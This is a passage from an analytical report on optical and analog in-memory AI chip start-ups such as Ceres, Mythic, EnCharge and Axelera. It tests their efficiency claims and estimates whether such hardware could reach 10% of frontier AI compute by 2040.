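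Ceres launched as Opticore in December 2024 with $5 million, according to *Opticore wins $5M seed funding to develop optical GPUs* (2024). Two years later it raised another $65 million from investors including Sequoia Capital and the memory maker Micron. Its main idea is to use fewer modulators than the many optical arrays that need one for every weight, or 65,536 for a 256-by-256 matrix. Ceres needs only 512 because it sends numbers one after another along 256 input channels and 256 weight channels.

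A small photodetector at each crossing combines the two streams and adds up 1,000 products before an ADC reads the total. Ceres's chief executive, Zaijun Chen, says in *Silicon photonics startup Ceres raises $65M to accelerate AI inference* (Wheatley, 2026) that the ADCs can therefore run at only about 20 megahertz, which saves a lot of energy. Cartlidge thought a similar, earlier proposal by Hamerly would probably need bulky lenses, but Ceres says its version fits on a standard chip.

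These figures imply 20 billion MACs per second at each crossing. The whole array would do about 2,600 trillion operations per second, or 58% of a B200's 8-bit peak, which would be remarkable for an optical chip. The 512 channels would have to take in about 10 terabytes of 8-bit numbers per second to keep up, more than a B200 reads from its memory.

The 100-fold claim is harder to accept. Semiconductor Today's *Ceres emerges from stealth with $65m* gives the baseline only as "traditional silicon accelerators", without specifying a chip or number format. If the baseline is a B200 at its 8-bit peak, Ceres can use at most 4.4 femtojoules per MAC. Each number that enters the array serves 256 MACs, and each MAC needs two numbers, so reading, converting and modulating a number can take at most 0.57 picojoules, even if the lasers and ADCs use no energy. The components in Anderson and colleagues'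 optical design take 12.4 picojoules for the same job, about 22 times as much. Ceres also streams its weights through the array instead of keeping them in place, so in single-user decode it faces the same memory limit as a GPU.

Neurophos has the more plausible figures, provided that its array works. According to daily.dev's summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article, its modulators are one ten-thousandth the size of current designs, and a million of them fit on a 5-by-5-millimetre chip. That is 40,000 weights per square millimetre, about 850 times as dense as Lightmatter's processor and slightly denser than IBM's 64-core phase-change chip.

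In an array with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, each conversion would serve a thousand MACs. For a 50-fold gain over the B200's 8-bit peak, each pair of input and output conversions could use at most 8.9 picojoules, but Anderson and colleagues' components use 20.4. Better converters could close that gap, but the circuits around the array are still under development. Duke Capital Partners' *Staff Analog Layout Engineer* is an advertisement for a job at Neurophos designing the custom electronics that connect directly to the optical chip. The reported gain is the company's own figure, and large cloud companies were still evaluating its test chips in 2026.

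Lumai's Iris Nova server has run the largest models of the four. A year before the launch, the company, another Oxford spin-off, had announced just over $10 million in funding, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Lumai Lands Funds to Push 3D Optical Computing*. That is very little for developing a server, which makes the demonstration more impressive. But the demonstration doesn't show how much of the arithmetic the optics performed or how much energy they saved.

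None of these four companies seems to have published the energy per token of a complete server, the measurement a buyer would need most. Lightmatter's *Nature* paper still has some of the fullest public figures for an optical processor running ordinary neural networks, but even these exclude the host computer.

In China, Lightelligence is the most prominent company with optical computing hardware. Its Tianshu array has a quarter as many weights as Ceres's array has crossings. Lightelligence promotes Tianshu more for its low latency than for its energy efficiency. The ZEN-2 chip from Shanghai is still a laboratory device.

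## Companies that sell in-memory computing chips

Electronic in-memory chips are closer to a real market than optical processors are. Mythic sells an analog chip, and Axelera, which makes a digital one, has more than 500 customers. Most of these chips go into cameras, robots and other devices outside data centres, a market the industry calls the edge. No company sells an analog chip that could hold even a small modern language model.

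### Mythic's first ten years

Dave Fick and Mike Henry, both from the University of Michigan, founded Mythic in 2012 under the name Isocline. The company's early work was for the US Air Force, on computer vision and GPS signals for high-altitude drones, according to DistilINFO's repost of a TechCrunch article.

Mythic unveiled its first chip, the M1108, in November 2020. Six months later it raised $70 million to start mass production, bringing its total funding to $165.2 million. It had sent samples to potential customers, but after nine years it had reported no sales revenue and named no customers, according to AIwire's *With $70M in New Series C Funding, Mythic AI Plans Mass Production* (2021).

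Mythic released a smaller chip, the M1076, in June 2021, and it is still the one the company sells, now as the M1. Mythic's *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* (2021) lists a capacity of 80 million weights, a speed of up to 25 trillion operations per second, and a power draw of 3 to 4 watts on typical complex models. That is 6 to 8 TOPS/W, though the true figure may be lower because the speed is a maximum and the power is typical. Even so, this was a good result for a 40-nanometre chip, since NVIDIA's H100 reached only 2.8 TOPS/W at 8 bits a year later.

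Mythic's chips were efficient but did not bring in enough money. In November 2022 Ty Garibay, its head of engineering, wrote that the company had used up its investors' money "before we could get to revenue" (Manners, 2022, *Mythic strapped for cash*). It survived on $13 million raised the following March, and Fick became chief executive. Mythic (2023) announced then that the M1076 was already shipping to customers such as Lockheed Martin, and that a successor, the M2000, would near production in 2024.

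The company never released a chip under the name M2000. Taner Ozcelik, who had founded NVIDIA's automotive business, took over as chief executive in June 2024, and the company redesigned its architecture and software. In December 2025 it raised another $125 million from investors including Honda and Lockheed Martin, bringing its total funding to about $300 million. Its next chip, Vanguard, is due in 2027.

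Flash is hard to build below 28 nanometres, so Vanguard uses two dies. Mythic's *Analog Era, Scaled Up* describes a 28-nanometre analog die with 30 million memory cells, paired with a 5-nanometre digital die. The digital side draws on Videantis, a German processor company that Mythic bought in January 2026. Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, calls the deal a partnership, but Taylor Wessing (2026), the law firm that advised Mythic, describes a completed acquisition.

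Videantis also brings experience with carmakers. Its technology runs rear-view cameras in over 30 million cars, though it had only about 20 employees when it was designing its own sample chips. On its website, Mythic counts these cars among the vehicles that already use "Mythic silicon". But the cars use Videantis's digital design, which a larger chip company licensed and manufactured, so they provide little evidence of how well analog computing works.

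### Testing Mythic's claims

Mythic (2025) claims 120 TOPS/W for its current architecture and an efficiency 100 times that of the best GPUs, including memory transfers. DCVC, the lead investor, called these "measured performance metrics, validated in production silicon" in *Mythic raises $125M to break through AI's power wall*.

The M1, the chip in production, achieves 6 to 8 TOPS/W, a factor of 14 to 19 below the claimed 120. One page of Mythic's website lists the M1's power as 0.7 watts instead of 3 to 4, but that would still give only 36 TOPS/W. Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026) attributes the 120 TOPS/W to the next generation of chips, for which Mythic is licensing new flash cells, and says the chips "are targeted to be" up to 100 times as efficient as GPUs. The figure could come from a test array, but it is a target for a product.

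Mythic's efficiency figure seems to cover very little of the chip. The company says one MAC takes 17 femtojoules, which works out to 118 TOPS/W. The figure therefore leaves almost no energy for control circuits or moving activations.

If 120 TOPS/W is 100 times better than a GPU, the GPU must be running at 1.2 TOPS/W, about a quarter of a B200's 8-bit peak. A GPU can easily be that inefficient when it decodes for a few users, but it is much more efficient on large multiplications. 120 TOPS/W would be 27 times the B200's peak and 16 times Rubin's estimated peak, which would still be excellent for a complete chip.

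Ozcelik told Harold that matrix multiplication is 95% of the problem and that the digital partner has to handle the other 5%. If energy divides the same way, then by the whole-system formula, the gain can't exceed 20-fold unless the digital part also improves. For a 100-fold gain, the digital part would have to be at least five times as efficient as a GPU, even if the analog part used no energy. This is a good reason to buy a digital chip designer, but the headline figure is open to doubt until the two dies run together.

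Mythic's claims about trillion-weight models are much harder to believe. The company says that in internal benchmarks it gets up to 750 times as many tokens per second per watt as NVIDIA's best GPUs. A trillion weights would fill 12,500 M1 chips. On Vanguard they would take about 33,000 analog dies, assuming one cell per weight, and twice as many if each signed weight needs a pair of cells.

Mythic's *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* advertises systems of "over 1,024" chiplets. With 30 million cells per chiplet, 1,024 chiplets hold about 31 billion weights, so a trillion-weight model would require loading new weights about 33 times per pass. The flash cells survive 100,000 writes, so they would wear out after roughly 3,000 passes. Writing the weights would also be far too slow to be practical.

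Mythic could build a bigger system but has not shown one, so the 750-fold figure must come from a simulation or a calculation. Some press coverage obscured this. SiliconANGLE's *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round* (2025) reported that Mythic had tested its chips on large language models. It also left out "per watt", which turned a claim about efficiency into one about speed.

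### EnCharge, TetraMem and Sagence

EnCharge AI, the company behind some of the SRAM-capacitor research described earlier, has the most interesting analog product after Mythic's. Its EN100 fits on an M.2 card, the small card that holds a laptop's storage. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) gives its speed as 200 trillion operations per second at about 8.25 watts, or 24 TOPS/W. That efficiency would be over five times the B200's 8-bit peak, though EnCharge doesn't say which number format its figure is for.

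Naveen Verma, the company's chief executive, cites 150 TOPS/W for matrix multiplication alone. If the EN100's arrays are that efficient, they use only about 16% of the card's power, and memory, data movement and control use the rest. The card's 24 TOPS/W is close to the 17 to 23 TOPS/W that the SMART-AIMC simulations, from the same group of researchers, gave for layers that run on analog arrays. The specification therefore looks realistic, even without independent tests.

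A language model would benefit much less from the card. Its 32 gigabytes of memory deliver 68 gigabytes per second, so Peddie calculates a limit of about 10 tokens per second for a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights. That bandwidth is 8.2 gigabytes per second per watt, compared with 8.0 for a B200, so the analog card has almost no advantage over the GPU when decoding for a single user. With 8-bit weights, it would need to process about 1,470 tokens at once to keep its arrays busy, compared with 280 on a B200. Long prompts and images can provide that much work, but generating an answer for one laptop user can't.

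EnCharge announced the EN100 in May 2025 and has since filled one early-access programme and opened a second. It has raised more than $144 million and targets customers in industrial automation, retail, logistics and defence. By November 2026 it had published no price, shipment figures or benchmarks and had named no customers.

TetraMem's chips use resistive memory. In October 2026 the company taped out the 12-nanometre MLX300, meaning that it sent the finished design to the factory. Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, reports that the chip is designed to hold up to 64 million 4-bit weights and that TetraMem is targeting more than 50 to 80 TOPS/W on audio, vision and small language models. The language models would have to be very small, since even the smallest GPT-2 has almost twice as many weights as the chip could store. An earlier 22-nanometre chip, the MLX200, has passed tests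 in silicon, which shows that the basic design works.

Sagence, founded in 2018 as Analog Inference, uses flash cells at very low currents. When it came out of stealth in November 2024, it claimed that its hardware could run Llama 2 70B with a tenth of the power of a GPU system. It planned to sell vision chips first and had no product on sale at the time, so the claim is best treated as a projection.

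### Companies that chose digital

Evangelos Eleftheriou, co-founder and technology chief of Axelera in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, helped lead IBM's analog research and wrote *Mixed-precision in-memory computing* (2018) with Le Gallo and others. But he chose digital SRAM arrays for Axelera's product. *The Landscape of Compute-near-memory and Compute-in-memory* (2024) reports that the company prefers digital arrays because they are immune to noise.

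Axelera's first chip, Metis, is made in a 12-nanometre process and rated at 15 TOPS/W, about twice the M1's efficiency. The company had shipped to its 500th customer by February 2026, when it raised $250 million. It has raised more than $450 million in total since 2021, according to *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M* (Dina, 2026). Its newer chip, Europa, is for generative AI. Axelera is also developing Titania, a chiplet for data centres, with an EU grant of up to €61.6 million.

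d-Matrix, in California, went straight to data centres. Its Corsair card has 2 gigabytes of SRAM with digital multipliers, which it can read at 150 terabytes per second, and a larger pool of slower memory. Llama 3 70B with 4-bit weights would need 18 cards to stay entirely in the fast memory. Investors valued d-Matrix at $2 billion in November 2025, when it raised $275 million.

Two other companies moved from analog to digital. Syntiant began with analog flash arrays, but its main processors are digital. It became known for chips that power Amazon's Alexa. It has since expanded into audio more broadly and bought two more audio companies in 2026 (Costelloe (2026), in *Syntiant Broadens AI Reach with 2 Acquisitions*). Rain AI, which Sam Altman backed, first wanted to train networks on analog memristor arrays. It later switched to digital in-memory computing, and in 2025 it was reportedly looking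 for a buyer after failing to close a large funding round.

Untether AI, a Canadian company that put digital processors beside SRAM, closed in June 2025, and AMD hired many of its engineers. Fractile, a British company founded in 2022, aims to compete with NVIDIA in chips for running large models. It had raised only $15 million when it came out of stealth, according to Fortune (2024).

| Product | Hardware | Main market | TOPS/W | Basis of the figure | Status in late 2026 |
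|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic M1 | Analog flash | Cameras, drones, robots | 6–8 | Published speed and typical power | On sale |
| Mythic Vanguard | Analog flash and digital die | Cars, robots, language-model servers | 120 | Target | Due in 2027 |
| EnCharge EN100 | Analog SRAM-capacitor | Laptops, industry, defence | 24 | Specification without benchmarks | Early access |
| TetraMem MLX300 | Analog resistive | Audio, vision, small language models | 50–80 | Target | Taped out |
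| Axelera Metis | Digital SRAM | Cameras, robots, industry | 15 | Published rating | On sale |

### Why analog sales have been so small

The fall in venture funding only partly explains why Mythic ran out of money in 2022. Funding for chip start-ups fell 46% that year, according to a figure cited in DistilINFO's repost, but Mythic had already spent ten years and most of $165 million without significant revenue, which gave investors another reason to stop. Investors had also been funding other designs. In April 2021, a month before Mythic's $70 million round, Groq raised $300 million and SambaNova $676 million, both for digital AI chips.

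Other AI chip companies can still raise large sums. Positron, which builds inference chips around consumer-grade memory, raised $875 million in September 2026, almost three times what Mythic has raised in total (Deutscher (2026), *Chipmaker Positron nabs $875M to speed up inference with consumer-grade memory*). Investors also fund more unusual hardware. Unconventional AI, which aims to compute with the physical behaviour of circuits, launched with a valuation of $4.5 billion, according to KSL's *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*. A shortage of money explains the timing of Mythic's near-failure better than its cause.

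Weak software probably did more harm. Bradbury's *Mythic launches power-sipping AI chip* explained that in 2021 developers had to retrain their networks for Mythic's chip before compiling them. Ozcelik has since made software a priority, which suggests the earlier tools weren't good enough. But Axelera also had to write a compiler for an unfamiliar chip, and it found hundreds of customers.

AI is reducing this problem for everyone. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview model took about three days to get one model's prompt processing running on AMD's MI355X GPU, work that used to take up to 12 months (Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). Analog chips may benefit less because their outputs vary slightly from run to run. A coding agent can check a digital program against known correct results, but testing an analog chip requires measuring accuracy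 over many inputs and several chips.

Good evidence supports the technical limits. Even by its maker's own figures, the whole EN100 card is only about one sixth as efficient as its arrays. Noise deterred Axelera from analog computing, and its technology chief knew that option very well. Moyer writes in *Aspinity Tackles Analog Variability* that manufacturing and environmental variations have "plagued other analog AI efforts", and Aspinity, which makes tiny analog chips for sensors, also had to design around them.

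These limits matter more because digital chips keep improving. In 2021 Mythic advertised that its chips used a tenth of the power of comparable digital chips, but Metis now has twice the M1's rated efficiency. Most of that difference is probably due to Metis's newer manufacturing process, which a digital design can adopt more easily than flash can. Mythic's next chip has slipped from 2024 to 2027. At an improvement rate of 29% to 40% a year, digital chips become two to nearly three times as efficient during a delay of that length.

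The cases therefore best fit a combination of the last two explanations. Analog arrays are efficient, but the complete chip keeps only part of the gain, and digital chips match that part before the next analog product is ready. Money and software then become problems because customers won't take a risk for a small advantage. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a few private companies, and selling edge chips is hard with any technology. Untether failed with a digital design, and Hailo, another digital edge specialist, agreed to a takeover by Microchip in September 2026 (Peddie (2026), in *Microchip acquires edge AI leader Hailo*).

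### Why cameras came first, and where that could lead

A security camera is an almost ideal use for a weight-stationary chip. It runs one small network for years, so the weights fit on the chip and slow writing hardly matters. It has little room for separate memory chips and can't get rid of much heat. Mythic's chip processes a frame of high-definition video in 33 milliseconds, just fast enough for 30 frames per second. An object missed in one frame will often be detected in the next, so occasional errors matter less.

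Mythic's planned Starlight product would put an analog chip directly under a camera's light-sensitive layer. Ozcelik says even a small digital processor would produce too much heat there. The chip and the light-sensitive layer together are meant to use less than a watt. Laptops are less suited to analog chips because their users expect to run many different models, including language models too large for the arrays.

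Success in these markets doesn't require record efficiency. Ambient Scientific's analog chip can listen for voice commands on 80 microwatts, and TechInsights' *Ambient Scientific* estimates that it does 0.3 billion operations per second at that power. That is 3.75 TOPS/W, slightly less than a B200's peak. The comparison matters a great deal to data-centre operators, who can keep a large chip busy and care mainly about the energy and money each token takes, but not to someone building a sensor, because a B200 can't run on a small battery.

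Edge sales could still help a company reach data centres by paying for better manufacturing yields, software and a second or third generation of chips. Axelera is trying this route with Titania. The route is longer for analog companies, because data centres lack the small models, fixed weights and single user that make cameras easy. In an interview excerpted in Image Sensors World's *Mythic image sensor* (2026), Ozcelik said that to compete with NVIDIA in data centres, Mythic's advantage "has to be at least one hundred times, hopefully more". Mythic's current chip has an advantage of less than two times over a B200's 8-bit peak, and roughly none over Rubin's.

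## What large-scale use before 2040 would require

A successful camera chip or pilot rack would not change frontier AI. To judge these technologies fairly, we need a threshold that can be checked in 2040 and a realistic schedule for reaching it.

### A testable threshold

One possible threshold for large-scale use is 10% of frontier compute, the hardware that trains and serves the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100s that would have the same peak speed. The central estimates for the five total 6.1 million. Ten percent of that is about 610,000, roughly the total used by SpaceXAI, the smallest user of the five.

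Only arithmetic done by the analog, in-memory or optical arrays should count toward large-scale use. A GPU with optical links would not qualify, and a hybrid server would count in proportion to the arithmetic its arrays do. Epoch AI warns that H100 equivalents are most accurate for training, where memory bandwidth matters less. The new hardware would mostly run trained models, so its share of the tokens that frontier models produce would be a fairer measure, but developers rarely publish the figures needed to calculate it.

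A second possible threshold, doubling the overall efficiency of frontier compute, is much harder to reach. By the whole-system formula, hardware ten times as efficient would have to take over work that now uses 56% of the energy. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If energy is split the same way and research stays digital, overall efficiency would double only if serving users took no energy. Moving work that uses 10% of the energy to such hardware would save only 9% of the total. The 10% threshold is therefore a modest standard for whether the hardware matters, and the rest of this section uses it.

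### From laboratory chip to data centre

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a digital chip for running neural networks, is the most encouraging precedent. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) explain in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that Google had discussed special hardware since 2006 but saw little reason to build it, because its data centres had spare capacity. In 2013 Google projected that it would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It then designed, verified, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months, aiming for ten times the cost-performance of GPUs.

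Google could move this fast because it avoided most of the difficult steps. The TPU was an ordinary digital chip made in a 28-nanometre process. It plugged into existing servers, as a GPU does, and ran programs written in TensorFlow, Google's software framework. The designers left out support for sparse networks to save time. Google was also the customer, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to try the chip.

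A start-up with an analog or optical chip has to go through all the steps:

1. **Product design:** combine the array with converters, memory and digital control.
2. **Foundry process:** find a factory that can make the cells or optical parts consistently.
3. **Packaging:** join the array to its digital chips and, for optical designs, to its lasers.
4. **Testing:** measure and calibrate every chip, since no two behave identically.
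5. **Compilers:** translate customers' models and show that they stay accurate.
6. **Customer trials:** run real workloads for long enough to expose failures.
7. **Volume production:** repeat all this at a competitive price.

Some of these steps can overlap, but a team that finds a fault in testing has to return to design. In *Photonic Integrated Circuit Architectures for Scalable System Objectives (PICASSO)* (2026), for example, DARPA, the US defence research agency, asks research teams to send their first optical circuits to a foundry in month 7 and deliver measurements in month 17. At ten months each, three attempts would take two and a half years, even if the redesigns took no time.

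| Precedent | Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Start of project to deployment | 15 months |
| Oriole's optical network | Research to commercial deployment | 3 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Start of development to first graphics card | About 7 years (2008–2015) |
| Mythic's analog chip | Founding of company to first chip | 8 years |
| Ayar Labs' optical links | Start of work to full production | More than 11 years so far |
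| Google TPU | First deployment to a large share of world compute | About 10 years |

Oriole, a British company, replaces electrical network switches with optical ones. The Next Web's *A UK startup says it can cut data centre network power* calls the company's three-year timeline unusually fast for photonic hardware. Co-packaged optics has taken longer, partly because of the lasers it needs. DARPA's *On-Chip Wavelength Generation for DWDM Photonic Transceivers* explains that lasers producing many wavelengths are expensive, unreliable and hard to stabilise, and that the lack of good commercial ones is a significant barrier to adoption. Optical processors that use many wavelengths may face the same problem.

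The last row of the table matters most for 2040. The TPU, a digital chip backed by one of the world's richest companies, entered data centres in 2015. By the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company, largely because of its TPUs. If TPUs made up at least half of Google's holdings, they had passed 10% of the world total after about a decade.

To reach 10% in 2040, a new technology should be in data centres by about 2030. That means volume production in 2029, customer trials in 2028 and a nearly final design in 2027. Neurophos and Ceres, which plan volume production in 2028, would be about a year ahead of this schedule if they avoid delays. Lightmatter's optical processor, listed for "2030+", would be on time only if it arrived in 2030.

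### How fast production would have to grow

Suppose the new hardware makes up 0.01% of the world's installed AI compute at the end of 2030. Reaching 10% ten years later takes a 1,000-fold increase in share, so the share has to double every year:

$$\left(\frac{10\%}{0.01\%}\right)^{1/10} \approx 2.0$$

If total compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the new hardware has to grow by a factor of $2g$.

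Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 amounted to about 20 million H100 equivalents, three times the total a year earlier. The five frontier developers probably used less than half of the compute in operation. But OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry, and in Epoch AI's illustration their combined share rises from 20% to about 80% within five years. By the 2030s, a tenth of frontier compute may be nearly as much as a tenth of all AI compute.

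Estimates of $g$ vary. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Compute Forecast* (Europe 2031) projects that growth in total capacity will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest features on advanced chips.

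The table starts from the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. The first two columns are based on the assumption that annual growth falls steadily from 2.2-fold in 2026, which Europe 2031 gives as the current rate, to 1.44-fold in 2030. In the middle column, an illustrative case, growth then settles at 1.5-fold.

| | Total grows 1.25-fold a year in the 2030s | Total grows 1.5-fold a year in the 2030s | Total grows 2.5-fold a year from 2026 |
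|---|---|---|---|
| World total, end of 2030 (H100 equivalents) | 380 million | 380 million | 2 billion |
| New hardware at 0.01% | 38,000 | 38,000 | 195,000 |
| World total, end of 2040 | 3.5 billion | 22 billion | 19 trillion |
| New hardware at 10% | 350 million | 2.2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| Yearly growth of new hardware | 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 5-fold |
| Its share of compute added in 2040 | 30% | 20% | 13% |

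The right-hand column would require an extraordinary change in the economy. OpenAI's data centres used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent in 2025. Even if efficiency improved by 40% every year, 19 trillion H100 equivalents would need more than 30 times the electricity the world now generates.

The scenario in the left-hand column is more realistic but still demanding. The new hardware would have to grow 2.5-fold a year for a decade, a pace the whole industry has sustained only since 2024. In 2040 alone, its makers would ship about 210 million H100 equivalents, over ten times all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. They would have to supply 30% of that year's new compute, because most of the installed base would date from years when their share was tiny. If operators retired chips after five years, the required share would fall to about 20%.

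At present speeds, even the starting point of 38,000 H100 equivalents would require about 29,000 of Ceres's planned processors, 380,000 of EnCharge's cards or over a million of Lightmatter's optical processors. A late start would require much faster growth, with the share quadrupling every year from 0.01% at the end of 2035.

### What public programmes and forecasters expect

Company roadmaps give the earliest dates, but these are for product releases rather than for reaching a given market share. The dates depend on the first commercial chip working and on large customers trusting a new supplier. Ceres's demonstration in March 2027 will be an early test and, according to Semiconductor Today, will include a live language model. The company's technology also had public support. According to USC Viterbi's *USC-Led Team Receives DARPA Grant to Develop Light-Based Computing Chips* (2024), Ceres's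 chief executive, Zaijun Chen, was leading a four-year photonic computing project that runs until about 2028.

ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, aims to cut the cost of AI hardware more than 1,000-fold. At the long-run growth rate of 32% a year in performance per dollar, digital chips would take about 25 years to achieve the same reduction. The programme started with £42 million over four years (Datacenter Dynamics, *UK's ARIA seeks ideas to cut AI compute costs*) and now has nearly £100 million. Its director assumes in *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost* (Bramhavar, 2023) that physical systems can do the core mathematics of AI far more cheaply and that models will tolerate the lower precision. Expert feedback later persuaded him that training hardware was especially neglected and that economics matters as much as technical ability.

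The programme has since moved closer to complete systems. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) describes how the programme had to aim at "moving targets" and began comparing new hardware with the latest commercial systems. Half its money now goes to a laboratory that plans to build an experimental rack every six months, each around an unproven technology. The first three racks test older GPUs, mixtures of accelerators and optical switching. None is built around an analog or optical multiplier, which suggests that these multipliers are further from a data-centre trial.

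DARPA's PICASSO programme has $35 million and two 18-month phases, and should end in mid-2029. DARPA says current optical AI processors "still struggle to compete with GPU-based systems". Its *PICASSO* attributes this to the repeated conversion of light into electricity, needed because optical signals weaken and pick up noise. The programme assumes that better circuits can overcome these problems with existing components, as electronic circuits compensate for imperfect transistors. It covers sensing as well as computing, and work on specific applications comes later. If products depend on its results, few could reach data centres by 2030.

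Academic reviewers are cautious too. In *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) are enthusiastic about photonics but write that it remains unclear when and how it will deliver a lasting system-wide advantage. Their roadmap relies on better design software and sets no date for large-scale use.

Patel and Singh conclude that photonic computing is not ready for production at frontier scale. They cite a projection that NVIDIA will keep 70–75% of accelerator revenue through the decade, which would leave 25–30% for Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and every start-up combined. Revenue figures could understate the share of cheaper chips, but the projection leaves little room for a new technology before 2030.

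Most forecasts of total compute extend the trends of existing chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the total would grow 2.25-fold a year to reach 100 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, with chips improving 1.35-fold a year and production growing 1.65-fold. If sales kept growing at their recent rate, the total would be nearer 140 million, so conventional chips are ahead of the forecast so far. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current growth can continue to 2030. These forecasts don't depend on a new kind of chip, and they show how much digital production such a chip would have to match.

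### What could shorten the path

A shortage of compute is probably the best commercial opening for these chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026. Where a site's electricity supply is the limit, a more efficient chip lets the operator sell more tokens, so it can be worth buying even at a high price.

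If the supply of EUV machines limits how much compute the world can build, older processes become more attractive. Factories can make 28-nanometre flash arrays and most photonic chips without EUV, so these would add to the world's compute instead of competing with advanced digital chips for production lines. The benefit would be smaller for designs such as Mythic's Vanguard, which also need advanced digital chips.

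More money is available than when Mythic nearly closed. Total AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. One percent of that annual rate is about $400 million, more than Mythic has raised in total. Five companies own 71% of AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so a single buyer could give a new chip a large market, as Google did for the TPU.

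Governments can help with the first orders. Under its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), the UK government will commit £150 million in advance to buying new inference chips and later spend another £250 million on specialised hardware. The first commitment equals about 0.02% of a year's global AI capital spending. A few orders of that size could take a new technology to the 0.01% starting point, though digital start-ups will also compete for them.

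AI could speed up the design work. Zhu and colleagues expect it to help simulate optical components, find new shapes for them and lay out whole circuits. Better simulation would be valuable because even small losses raise the laser power needed. In their model, another 3 decibels of loss doubles that power, and so does one more bit of output precision. AI could also write compilers and adapt models to noisy hardware.

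But AI can't do much to shorten the months a chip spends in the factory. At ten months per attempt, a team starting in early 2027 would get at most four attempts before mid-2030. Better design tools might help the team make more progress with each attempt, which could decide whether a small company succeeds. Digital designers will have the same tools, however, so faster design helps a challenger catch up only if its technology has more room to improve.

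### What could lengthen it

Existing software gives existing chips an advantage. Jouppi and colleagues made the TPU compatible with programs written for CPUs and GPUs so that Google's developers could move them quickly. Makers of analog chips have to offer the same convenience and also convince users that the chips' small errors don't matter. McMahon's point about decades of algorithms designed for electronics also applies here.

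Models may also change before the hardware is ready. In 2016, most chip architects were working on accelerators for convolutional networks, the type usually used for images, but these made up only 5% of the TPU's workload in Google's data centres. The TPU handled this workload because its designers had planned for the networks of 2015 and beyond as well as those of 2013. The models it ran had between 5 million and 100 million weights, and ten years later frontier models are around 10,000 times larger. A chip designed in 2027 around today's attention layers or mixtures of experts could face a similar change by the time it reached volume production, so hardware that multiplies any matrix would be safer than hardware built for one type of layer.

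Depending on a single supplier is another risk. If a start-up fails, as Luminous and Untether did, its customers lose replacements, software updates and the next generation of chips. A cautious operator would keep enough GPUs to take over the work, which reduces the saving. A licence to manufacture the chips elsewhere would help, but analog cells and optical parts are harder to move between factories than digital designs. Google avoided the problem by owning the TPU's design, so a large buyer might prefer to acquire a start-up rather than depend on one.

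Growth takes longer at larger scales. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning and use, and projects that this will delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. In the slowest-growing case above, the new hardware has to grow more than 9,000-fold, or almost four tenfold increases. The delay might be shorter than four years, because the chips could go into existing data centres. Even so, a schedule that only just reaches 10% in 2040 leaves no room for delays.

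### Older factories and export controls

Bramhavar hopes that new kinds of hardware will reduce dependence on the most advanced chip factories. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* presents this as a way to improve access to AI and support economic growth, and doesn't discuss export controls. But reducing this dependence is relevant to export controls, because they work partly by restricting access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

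Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If a 28-nanometre analog chip could run frontier models as cheaply as a GPU, a country without advanced chip factories could make much more of its own compute, and controls on advanced lithography would be less effective.

Export controls would still be of some use, because the complete systems proposed so far also need advanced digital chips, high-bandwidth memory or both. Governments could also restrict chips by what they can do instead of how they are made. Some British designers may already need permission to sell abroad, and the UK government is working with them on export licences.
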